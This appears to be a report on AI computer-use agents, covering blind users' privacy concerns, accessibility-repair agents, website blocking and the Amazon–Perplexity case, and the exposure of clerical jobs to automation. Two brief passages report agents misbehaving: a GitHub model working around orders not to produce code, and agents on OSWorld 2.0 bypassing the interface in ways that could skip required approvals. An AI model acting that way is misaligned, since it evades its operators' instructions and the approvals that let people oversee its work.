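For many blind people, the alternative to AI is a human reader, who also sees the private information. Silverman and colleagues asked users of image-description tools whether they would prefer a tool or a person to describe sensitive material. Among blind and low-vision users, 60 per cent would choose the tool if it neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16 per cent would if it shared them with a technology company. Sighted users gave similar answers, at 55 and 21 per cent.

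Blind users are therefore quite willing to let software read private documents, but few want a company to have the pictures. An agent that ran entirely on the user's computer would suit them better than one that relies on a remote model, but the strongest agents are remote. Some participants also said that their employers had banned AI tools for privacy reasons, and that the tools would have made them much better at their jobs.

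Disabled participants valued independence somewhat more than others did. Thirty-six per cent of them put privacy ahead of the independence and efficiency that AI offers, compared with 43 per cent of non-disabled participants. But when a technical problem involved an account number, 75 per cent of disabled participants wanted help from a human instead of a chatbot. Similarly, some participants in the three-week trial kept the agent away from banking and passwords.

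### Agents and accessible design

If a customer's agent can operate a badly built form, the form's owner has less reason to fix it. Some people therefore fear that agents will become an excuse for inaccessible software. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that if developers put off making the agents themselves accessible, they will keep excluding users who do not fit the developers' assumptions.

An agent would also be a poor replacement for an accessible page. It costs money to run, takes time and makes mistakes, whereas a properly labelled button works reliably. Screen-reader users also have the most difficulty checking what an agent has done when a page has no labels, so a company that leaves them out saves a little work but makes each of these users spend longer checking.

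Others argue that agents give companies a new reason to build accessible pages. GitHub's *Building a general-purpose accessibility agent* points out that agents can read the accessibility tree and act on it. A shop that wants agents to buy from it would then benefit from labelling its buttons, which would also help screen-reader users. But this incentive weakens as agents get better at working from screenshots.

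Agents can also repair software directly. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has been testing an agent that reviews changes to its own website's code. The agent has examined 3,535 proposed changes, and GitHub reports a "resolution rate" of 68 per cent. The most common problems included unclear page structure, controls without clear names and images without text descriptions. Engineers can fix these before the change reaches users, so users don't have to work around them.

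GitHub set the agent to stop and refer people to its accessibility team when code is too complex or involves elements such as drag and drop, rich text editors and data grids. Data grids and text editors are common in office software, so the agent avoids some of the repairs that would matter most to a blind clerk. GitHub warns that code can pass automatic checks and still be unusable. Simple automatic tools can detect problems with only 35 of the 55 requirements at the two levels of the accessibility guidelines that GitHub aims to meet. The resolution rate therefore does not show how much easier the site became for disabled people to use.

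The agent works as well as it does partly because GitHub's staff had already recorded and fixed many accessibility problems by hand, which gave the agent good examples. A company that had never done this work would probably get worse results. GitHub also had to add instructions to stop the model from getting around its orders not to produce code, a mild case of the behaviour that BLIND-ACT measures.

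AI could also create new barriers. According to GitHub, language models tend to write inaccessible code because they learned from decades of it. In *Building a general-purpose accessibility agent*, a comment on GitHub's project, Gustafson likewise describes coding models as biased towards repeating the web's accessibility failures. Since AI now writes much new software, careless use could add accessibility errors faster than repair agents remove them. WebAIM counted more errors per home page in 2026 than in 2025, but its count does not show how many came from AI.

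### Legal duties

Laws limit how far a company or government can rely on visitors' agents to make up for an inaccessible website. In the United States, a 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments, including public schools and universities, to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.1 at level AA. The requirement applies even when an outside company supplies the software. The standard covers the content itself, so a page that fails it does not comply just because some visitors have agents that can use the page.

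Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts also got an extra year, until 26 April 2028. The law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ Extends Digital Accessibility Compliance Dates Under Title II of the ADA* notes that the department signalled a further review of the requirements, so they could still change.

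The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. Accessibility organisations had opposed a delay, arguing that even complex learning software can be accessible if designers plan for it from the start, and that postponement would penalise institutions that had prepared. The department replied that the delay mainly helped institutions that could not comply in time.

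In this debate, a member of Congress told the Department of Justice that current technology, including generative AI, could not reliably convert scientific and mathematical materials at scale without human oversight, and warned against rushing. He was arguing for more time, not for leaving pages inaccessible, and his argument depended on AI being too weak to make the repairs. As AI improves, the same reasoning would favour earlier deadlines, although others could start to argue that visitors' agents make the repairs unnecessary.

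The European Accessibility Act, which has applied in the European Union since 28 June 2025, covers many private businesses, including those offering online shopping, consumer banking and e-books. It mainly concerns consumer products and services, so much of the internal software used for clerical work falls outside it. A blind clerk may therefore have stronger legal support when shopping online than when using an employer's invoicing system, although employers have separate duties to accommodate disabled staff.

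### Websites that block agents

Even a reliable agent can't help its user on a website that blocks it. Amazon has tried to block the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can browse and buy products in a user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal warning, then sued in November 2025.

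Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Perplexity likely needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, paused the order a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

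On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon, while its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses the store. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

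Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling settled only whether the temporary ban could stand. Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke a contract or caused other harm, and the decision does not require Amazon to make its store work with agents.

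The ruling may also not protect agents that run on a company's own computers. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. OpenAI's Operator, which blind participants tried in the Morae study, worked through a remote browser on OpenAI's computers. People who own only a phone would need this kind of agent to use desktop software, so they may have less legal protection than people who can run an agent on their own computer.

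Shops have reasons to be wary of agents. An agent that chooses the wrong product or invents an answer can cause returns and complaints, and a shop that cannot recognise agents cannot treat them differently from human customers. Amazon also has a commercial reason to be wary, because its own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, whereas Comet can compare prices across shops.

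The Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined by the browser maker Mozilla and three other groups, argued in April that Amazon's position would let websites forbid screen readers and other accessibility tools. A screen reader does not choose products or send pictures of the page to a remote model, so a court could have treated it differently from a shopping agent. But like an agent, it works with the user's permission and usually without the website's. If the user's permission were not enough, screen reader developers would have had to rely on websites to tolerate their software.

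Some automated systems already force people to switch off assistive technology. One blind or low-vision participant in the American Foundation for the Blind survey had to take an online English test to get a contract. The test carried stern warnings against having other programs open, so the participant closed the screen reader and paid a friend to click the buttons. A website that blocks all automation could put someone who depends on an agent in the same position.

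Such a user has no good choice, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, and one that hides its identity may break the site's rules and get the user's account suspended. Access can also disappear suddenly when a site changes its policy or a developer changes the agent. Another survey participant said that an update that changed how a screen reader and voice assistant worked was "extremely stressful and involved an emergency". A person who loses an agent can go back to a screen reader, voice control or a switch if the website itself is accessible, but otherwise cannot use the site at all.

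## Which clerical jobs consist of work that agents can do?

Clerical jobs include a lot of work that agents can do, but few consist entirely of it. Data entry jobs come closest. Bookkeepers, secretaries and customer service staff also do work that depends on judgement, other people or unwritten knowledge. Researchers disagree about which jobs are most exposed to AI, mainly because they measure different things.

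### Routine work

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined routine tasks as those that follow explicit rules, and argued that computers replace workers in such tasks, whether mental or manual. In solving non-routine problems and in complex communication, it said, computers complement workers by making their time more productive. Entering an invoice is routine in this sense because someone could write instructions for every step, while persuading an angry supplier to wait another week for payment is non-routine.

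Much routine clerical work stayed with people because a conventional program must be given all its rules in advance. A bookkeeper may know, without ever having told anyone, that one supplier lists delivery charges on a separate page and that another always bills a month late. Invoices also arrive as scans, spreadsheets and sentences in an email, and many office programs have no API that another program could use to enter them.

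Other tasks were too rare to be worth automating. Suppose a programmer charges $5,000 to automate a task that takes a clerk three minutes. At $30 an hour, the clerk's time costs $1.50 per case, so the program pays for itself only after about 3,300 cases, not counting maintenance. A large bank might handle that many in a day, but a small firm with 40 cases a month would need almost seven years.

### Scripts that replay clicks

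Companies that could not connect two programs through an API often used robotic process automation. This software operates a program through its interface, as an agent does, but replays a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. To enter invoices, a script might read a row of a spreadsheet, click the supplier field, type the name, press Tab twice, type the amount, click "Save" and move on to the next row.

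Such a script breaks easily. If an update moves the "Save" button or adds a field, a script that clicks at fixed positions may miss the button or type the amount into the wrong box. A script that finds controls by name can handle a moved button but not a renamed one. Unusual cases also cause errors. A credit note looks much like an invoice but reduces what the firm owes, so a script without a rule for credit notes may record one as another bill. Developers can add a rule for every exception they think of, but each rule makes the script longer and more expensive to maintain.

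An agent checks the screen before each action, so it can look for the button if it has moved, and it may recognise a credit note even if its instructions don't mention one. It also needs little preparation, so the small firm with 40 cases a month can pay for each attempt instead of paying $5,000 in advance. Agents could therefore do many of the small, irregular tasks that were never worth paying a programmer to automate.

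The firm gives up predictability in return. A script does the same thing every time it gets the same screen and data. Developers can test it, auditors can read it, and when it fails, it usually fails at the same step until someone repairs it. An agent may handle two identical invoices differently, and its mistakes may be scattered among hundreds of correct entries. It may also bypass the visible interface, as agents sometimes did on OSWorld 2.0, and so could skip a required approval.

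A firm can combine the two methods. An agent writes the script and repairs it after an update, the script processes most cases cheaply, and the agent handles the cases the script rejects. The script must still detect unusual cases, and the credit note shows how it can fail to do so.

### Clerical employment and projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published new employment projections in August 2026. The table shows five large or typical clerical occupations from its list *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

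| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | 2,443,700 | −6.0% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
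| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |

Together these occupations provide 8.8 million jobs, about one in twenty in the United States. The bureau projects they will lose about 531,000 jobs by 2035, while total employment grows by 3.5 per cent. Data entry has by far the steepest projected decline, but it makes up only 1.5 per cent of the 8.8 million jobs. Whether agents can do a large part of clerical work therefore depends mostly on the other four occupations, where tasks are more mixed.

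AI is only one cause of the projected losses. The bureau also expects employers to replace data entry workers with mobile data capture and optical character recognition, an older technology that turns images of text into machine-readable text, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

The projections are also a poor guide to what more capable agents would do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows employment in office and administrative support as a whole falling by 4.0 per cent, or 752,100 jobs. The previous edition showed a fall of 3.9 per cent, or 761,900 jobs. Agents improved greatly between the two editions, but the figures barely changed because the bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a long-term change, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give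 reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

### Ratings of what AI could do

Researchers who want to know which jobs AI could affect usually estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that people already use it for. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, describes the usual method in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026). Most studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks and how important each one is. Researchers score the tasks and take a weighted average:

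*E* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the score of task *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is its importance.

A job's measured exposure depends heavily on how researchers score its tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked human experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Some tasks met this test only if someone built extra software around the model. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, one version of the measure leaves these tasks out, another counts them at half weight and a third counts them in full. If a job has ten equally important tasks, and four meet the test with the model alone and another four only with extra software, the job is 40, 60 or 80 per cent exposed, depending on the version.

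This choice matters a lot for clerical work, much of which takes place inside programs that a chatbot cannot operate. A computer-use agent is a general-purpose form of the extra software. The ratings assume AI no more advanced than that of mid-2023, more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI released such agents, so the version that counts these tasks in full has become more relevant as agents have improved. Office work scores very high in any case. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* used one version of the measure and found that language models could in theory perform 90 per cent of office and administrative tasks, compared with 94 per cent in computing and mathematics.

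The ILO's own index covers jobs worldwide. Its first version, from 2023, relied mainly on ratings by GPT-4. For the latest, from May 2025, researchers combined AI ratings with a survey of workers and a review by experts. One in four jobs is potentially exposed to generative AI, according to the ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. Only 3.3 per cent of jobs fall into the highest category of exposure, according to The People Space's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Clerical jobs score highest, led by data entry clerks, payroll clerks and typists. Even in the highest category, the researchers found almost no jobs made up entirely of tasks that AI could do.

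### What people use AI for

Anthropic and Microsoft have more direct evidence because they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic matches work-related requests to O*NET tasks. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings suggest AI could speed it up, and it gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude than to those where Claude only assists. Microsoft matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to broader work activities and accounts for how often the model succeeds.

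Data entry ranks high by this method too. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude can handle large parts of a data entry keyer's work, after adjusting for its success rate.

Clerical automation may also be hard to see from chats alone, because a company can build Claude into its invoicing system without any clerk opening a chat window. In an earlier edition of its index, from 2025, Anthropic found that office and administrative tasks were more common in requests from companies' own software than on its chat site. Claude did the task with little human input in 77 per cent of these business uses, compared with about 50 per cent of uses on the chat site.

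Neither company's measure records whether the people using AI hold the job in question. A shop owner who asks Claude to sort receipts adds to the figures for bookkeeping clerks, and a clerk whose employer uses another company's model does not appear in them.

For its June 2026 index report, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed use suggested and lower than the theoretical ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and an understanding of context. About 30 per cent of respondents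 worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, so the survey is weak evidence about clerks.

### What workers want AI to do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers which tasks they would like to hand over to AI. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Before rating a task, the workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, confirmed that they knew the task, and considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job to automation. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current AI could do the tasks.

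The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, but only about 7 per cent averaged 4 or more. The most common reason, given in 69 per cent of the favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed or that made them worry about losing their jobs.

The correlation between what workers wanted automated and what experts thought AI could do was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Shao and colleagues therefore divide tasks into four groups. Tasks that AI can do get a "green light" if workers want them automated and a "red light" if they don't. Tasks that workers want automated but AI can't yet do are opportunities for research, and the rest have low priority.

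The workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a scale from H1, where the agent works alone, to H5, where it cannot function without a person. The two groups chose the same level for only 26.9 per cent of tasks. For 47.5 per cent, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The experts placed routine tasks with results that are easy to check near the H1 end, and much clerical work fits this description. A clerk may therefore want to stay involved in a task that an AI expert would hand over completely.

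The wishes and ratings date from January to May 2025, so the experts' view of AI is now out of date. Shao and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and two sites for paid online work, and clerks who rarely use such sites may feel differently.

### Why the rankings differ

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk of automation (2013, 2017) is the oldest in wide use, and it put office and administrative support at the top. It predates modern language models and relied on experts' judgements of whether whole occupations could be automated. Those experts expected creative and analytical work to remain out of reach. Felten, Raj and Seamans instead compared what AI can do with the abilities a job requires, such as understanding speech and reasoning. Business, finance and computing jobs rank high on their measure because people in those jobs use such abilities constantly. But an overlap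 in abilities does not show that AI could take over a task, because AI may only help a worker, such as a lawyer, do it faster.

The rankings also differ in how exposure relates to pay. In a comparison that the ILO reports, Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so lower-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. The correlation is positive for the scores of Felten and colleagues (0.54) and Eloundou and colleagues (0.42), so higher-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. It is also positive (0.28) for the ILO's 2023 index, even though clerical jobs already ranked highest in that index. This is possible because many of the lowest-paid jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, are physical and barely exposed, whereas US clerical pay is closer to the middle. The median bookkeeping clerk earns $50,670 a year, almost the same as the median for all US workers.

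An occupational group with moderate average exposure can include some of the most exposed jobs in the economy. Office and administrative support, for example, includes typists, who mostly handle text, and shipping and inventory clerks, who handle goods. The ILO found that exposure varies more within this group than within higher-skilled ones.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to reconcile the measures of exposure. It ranked occupations on five measures, three based on ratings and two on observed use, and grouped the occupations into four levels. The top level contains 206 of 831 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. The bureau stresses that these levels are not forecasts of employment, and it projects that customer service will shrink by 5.3 per cent while web development will grow by nearly 4 per cent. Levanon, who writes a newsletter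 on the labour market, argues that exposure rankings have pointed to the wrong jobs, because recent US declines have been in clerical and sales work more than in the professions.

All five measures also share the weakness of treating an occupation as a set of separate tasks, so they don't account for how one task depends on another.

### A bookkeeping clerk's tasks

The table sorts common bookkeeping tasks into three groups. An agent can finish a task alone if the rules are clear and software can catch most errors, so that nobody has to check every case. A person needs to check the agent's work if it can usually produce a good result but some errors would otherwise go unnoticed. A person has to do the remaining tasks. The sorting is a judgement based on how agents perform on short and long tasks, and better agents would move some tasks into groups that need less human work.

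| An agent can finish | An agent can finish with checking | A person is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter standard invoices from regular suppliers | Assign expenses to the right accounts | Approve payments |
| Match invoices with orders when the figures agree | Investigate differences between bank and company records | Confirm a supplier's new bank details by telephone |
| Pair bank transactions with identical entries in the books | Prepare payroll and tax figures | Settle a dispute with a customer |
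| Calculate interest and balances | Prepare the monthly accounts | Handle cash and paper cheques |
| Send standard payment reminders | Draft replies to unusual questions about a bill | Decide how to treat a transaction with no precedent |

Matching an invoice with an order is a good task for an agent because software can check the figures from one document against the other. If the agent misreads $1,450 as $1,540, the figures no longer match and the software can flag the case for a person. Even an agent that gets 15 per cent of such cases wrong may be useful if the software catches nearly all the errors.

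Assigning expenses to accounts is harder to check. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as both a debit and a credit, and the two totals must be equal. But they are still equal if an agent records the electricity bill as rent. The error may go unnoticed until someone sees that rent has risen, or it may end up in the tax return. All such errors carry over into the monthly accounts. Preparing those accounts also takes a long series of steps that depend on one another, and agents have been least reliable at this kind of work.

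An agent can easily click the button that approves a payment, but a firm wants a second person to be responsible for the decision. An agent that both enters and approves a bill removes that safeguard. The telephone call about new bank details serves a similar purpose, because criminals send convincing requests to redirect payments and a call to a known number can expose the fraud.

How much of the clerk's time an agent would save depends on how long its work takes to check, as well as on the share of tasks it can do. Suppose the clerk works 40 hours a week, with 16 hours in each of the first two groups and 8 in the third. If checking a task takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do it, the clerk still has 8 + 16*c* hours of work. That is 12 hours if checking takes a quarter of the time and 20 if it takes three-quarters. An exposure score that counted the first two groups in full would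 be 80 per cent in both cases. A blind bookkeeper, for whom checking takes longer, would have more hours left.

### What an administrative assistant's software doesn't show

Some of the most valuable office work never appears on a task list. For example, an agent can find a free slot for a meeting that has to move, but a good human assistant may also know that one of the two clients has already had to reschedule twice and will take offence at another change.

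*A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes assistants who use AI for the routine part of their jobs and do the rest themselves. Deanna Danger, executive assistant to the chief information officer of Vanderbilt University, uses ChatGPT and Copilot to take notes in meetings so that she can participate. She says work that used to take her hours now takes less than five minutes.

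Stephanie Martinez, an executive assistant at the webinar company Sequel.io, handles most of its invoices and billing. When the company wanted more customer reviews, she used AI to search its correspondence for satisfied customers and draft messages to them. Her employer, Oana Manolache, once wrote that she would fire anyone who didn't use AI, but says it could not replace Martinez. Manolache says AI might replace the traditional assistant, but that the job has changed. The work she values most is bringing the team together, making judgement calls and understanding how executives get on with the people they deal with.

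These examples probably make the occupation look better than it is. Danger and Martinez are enthusiastic users of AI, and several others whom Savage quotes train or coach assistants. Both women are also executive assistants, who are not counted among the 1.9 million secretaries and administrative assistants in the employment table. Some assistants get little chance to do more than routine work. Melissa Peoples, who coaches executive assistants, describes bosses who tell their assistants that they are not smart enough to be in the room and should just bring the coffee. An assistant in that position may have the same job title and software as a trusted one but do far less work that is beyond an agent's abilities.

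## When agents take over tasks, do jobs disappear?

When agents take over part of a job, each invoice or customer enquiry needs fewer hours of human work. Employment then falls unless lower prices lead customers to buy much more of the service, or people take on new tasks. These changes have sometimes kept employment up. US banks, for example, employed slightly more tellers while cash machines spread, though teller jobs later declined. The numbers of typists and bookkeeping clerks have also fallen.

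### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks. A firm assigns each task to people or to capital, which includes machines and software. They order the tasks from *N* − 1 to *N*, with those that people do best relative to machines at the upper end. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest.

In the simplest version, labour's share of income equals *N* − *I*. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, workers receive 60 per cent of income. If agents become able to do more tasks and *I* rises to 0.5, that share falls to 50 per cent, which is the displacement effect. But automation also cuts costs, so firms produce more and need more of the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Total income would have to grow by 20 per cent to keep workers' total pay at its old level. New tasks that suit people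 can restore labour's share. If *N* rises to 1.1, the share returns to 60 per cent, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

The productivity effect is only as large as the savings from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly capable machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. One of their examples is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff even though people generally consider it poor.

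Clerical work was once a source of new tasks. As machines spread through US farming, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 per cent in about 1850 to 17 per cent in about 1870, but factories and later offices created new jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement by automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7 per cent a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent. Displacement was therefore already outpacing new tasks before computer-use agents existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these effects from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital do not explain. If workers lost bargaining power for reasons unrelated to automation, the method would attribute the resulting fall in labour's share to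 automation.

### A worked example

Suppose agents take over 40 per cent of the hours in a bookkeeping service, and checking their work takes a quarter of the hours saved. The hours needed for each unit of service, such as one client's monthly accounts, fall to

1 − 0.40 + (0.25 × 0.40) = 0.70 of the original.

Suppose also that labour made up 60 per cent of the original price and other costs 40 per cent, and that the agents cost 2 per cent of the original price. If the firm passes on all its savings, the new price is

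(0.60 × 0.70) + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.84 of the original.

The effect on jobs now depends on the demand elasticity, *ε*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *ε* is constant, customers buy 0.84^(−*ε*) times as much as before, and employment, measured in hours, is

0.70 × 0.84^(−*ε*).

| Demand elasticity | Change in employment if the firm passes on all savings | Change if it passes on half |
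|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30% | −30% |
| 0.5 | −24% | −27% |
| 1 | −17% | −24% |
| 2 | −1% | −17% |
| 3 | +18% | −10% |

In the bookkeeping example, employment stays the same if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.05. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, puts this break-even elasticity at 1, because labour is the only cost in his model, so any saving in labour lowers the price by the same proportion. In the bookkeeping example, rent, software and other costs don't fall, so the price drops by only 16 per cent although the hours drop by 30 per cent.

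The result depends heavily on how much of the saving reaches customers. A firm with few competitors might keep half, and the break-even elasticity would then be about 4.3. The result also depends on the price of the agents. If they cost 15 per cent of the service's original price instead of 2 per cent, the service would be only 3 per cent cheaper, and at an elasticity of 1 employment would fall by 28 per cent instead of 17 per cent. The more expensive agent is a so-so technology, because it replaces just as many hours but creates less extra demand.

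The calculation also leaves out new tasks. If staff spent a tenth of the original hours on something new, such as advising clients on cash flow, the loss at an elasticity of 1 would shrink from 17 to 11 per cent. It could shrink further if the advice attracted customers.

The example is too optimistic for many clerks, because their employers don't sell bookkeeping. Suppose clerks' wages make up 2 per cent of the price of a manufacturer's furniture. The same agents would make the furniture about half a per cent cheaper, and clerical employment would fall by about 29 per cent even if demand for the furniture had an elasticity of 2. Any large increase in demand for clerical work would have to come from inside the firm, for example from managers who start asking for weekly accounts.

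Demand elasticity can also change as a product becomes cheaper. Bessen describes how output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Later, most people had nearly all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of the later losses. Cheaper bookkeeping may likewise increase demand from some customers but not others. A café owner who does the accounts once a year might pay for monthly accounts if they were cheap, whereas a large company already processes every invoice it receives and doesn't need more bookkeeping.

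### Typists and bank tellers

Typists lost their jobs even though people kept typing. Word processors and personal computers let managers write their own letters, so much of the work moved to other people's jobs. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the United States had 282,000 full-time word processors and typists in 2000 and 183,000 in 2006, a fall of 35 per cent. The series starts long after word processors reached offices, so it misses their early effects. It also doesn't distinguish typists who lost their jobs from those who became administrative assistants. Agents could easily move work to other people's jobs in the same way. A manager who can ask an agent to file an expense claim may stop passing it to an assistant.

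Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived the automation of some of its tasks. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of US cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Bessen's figures in Econlife's *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (2015). Cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Bessen explains that handling cash also became a less important part of the job, and tellers who knew their customers could sell them profitable financial services.

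Some of the growth in teller jobs may have come from changes in the law as well as from cheaper branches. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Tellers also became a smaller share of the workforce, since total employment grew by more than 5 per cent over those 17 years.

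The growth didn't last. The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall in teller employment since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent. In June 2011, President Obama used cash machines as an example of lost jobs. Bessen's figures contradict him for the years up to 2002, but the decline had begun by the time he spoke.

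The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* attributes the decline mainly to online banking. Cash machines took over one task at the branch, whereas customers who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a branch at all. Invoicing could change in a similar way. An agent that types invoices into an accounting program still leaves the exceptions to a clerk. If suppliers' and customers' systems exchanged the data directly, there would be no invoices to type and fewer exceptions.

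### Bookkeepers and the value of expertise

Spreadsheets and accounting software took over much of the routine work of bookkeeping clerks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of US bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. Over the same period, their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a higher number of clerks for 2025, but it counts jobs differently.

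Stock and inventory clerks also did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, but their numbers grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their typical pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour. Exposure measures would have predicted similar results for both occupations. Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the tasks that were left. Bookkeeping clerks kept the problems that require training, such as deciding how to treat an unusual transaction. Fewer people can do that work, so it pays more. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept counting, weighing and stocking. Almost anyone can do those tasks, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

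To test this explanation, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They judged how expert a task was by its vocabulary, since rare words specific to one field usually indicate specialised knowledge. Across 303 occupations, losing inexpert tasks went with higher pay and lower employment, while losing expert tasks went with lower pay and higher employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

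The bookkeeping figures cover almost four decades of change, so they cannot isolate the effect of spreadsheets. They also don't show that individual clerks got a raise, because average pay would rise if the least expert clerks left. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that jobs may also have been lost because firms had all the bookkeeping they needed. That would explain the decline in employment, but not by itself the higher pay.

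Applied to agents, the argument implies that which tasks they take over matters as much as how many. If an agent enters standard invoices and a clerk investigates the exceptions, the job requires more expertise, pays better and employs fewer people. But agents can already attempt some of the expert work, such as assigning expenses to accounts or preparing tax figures. If they become reliable at it, the clerk might be left with opening the post, banking cheques and telephoning suppliers. More people could do that job, and it would probably pay less. Autor and Thompson's theory would then predict more workers in the occupation, but only if there were enough of these tasks to employ them.

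### Tasks that agents cannot do

A job may survive because it includes a single task that an agent cannot do. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would happen and when employers would instead need fewer people.

The optimistic case relies on the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model multiplies the quality of every task together to get the value of the whole. Suppose a client's accounts depend on data entry of quality 0.9 and advice of quality 0.6, so the service scores 0.54. If an agent does the data entry equally well and the bookkeeper uses the free time to raise the advice to 0.8, the score rises to 0.72. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that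 in such cases partial automation can raise workers' income, and that measures of average exposure to automation overstate the loss of work.

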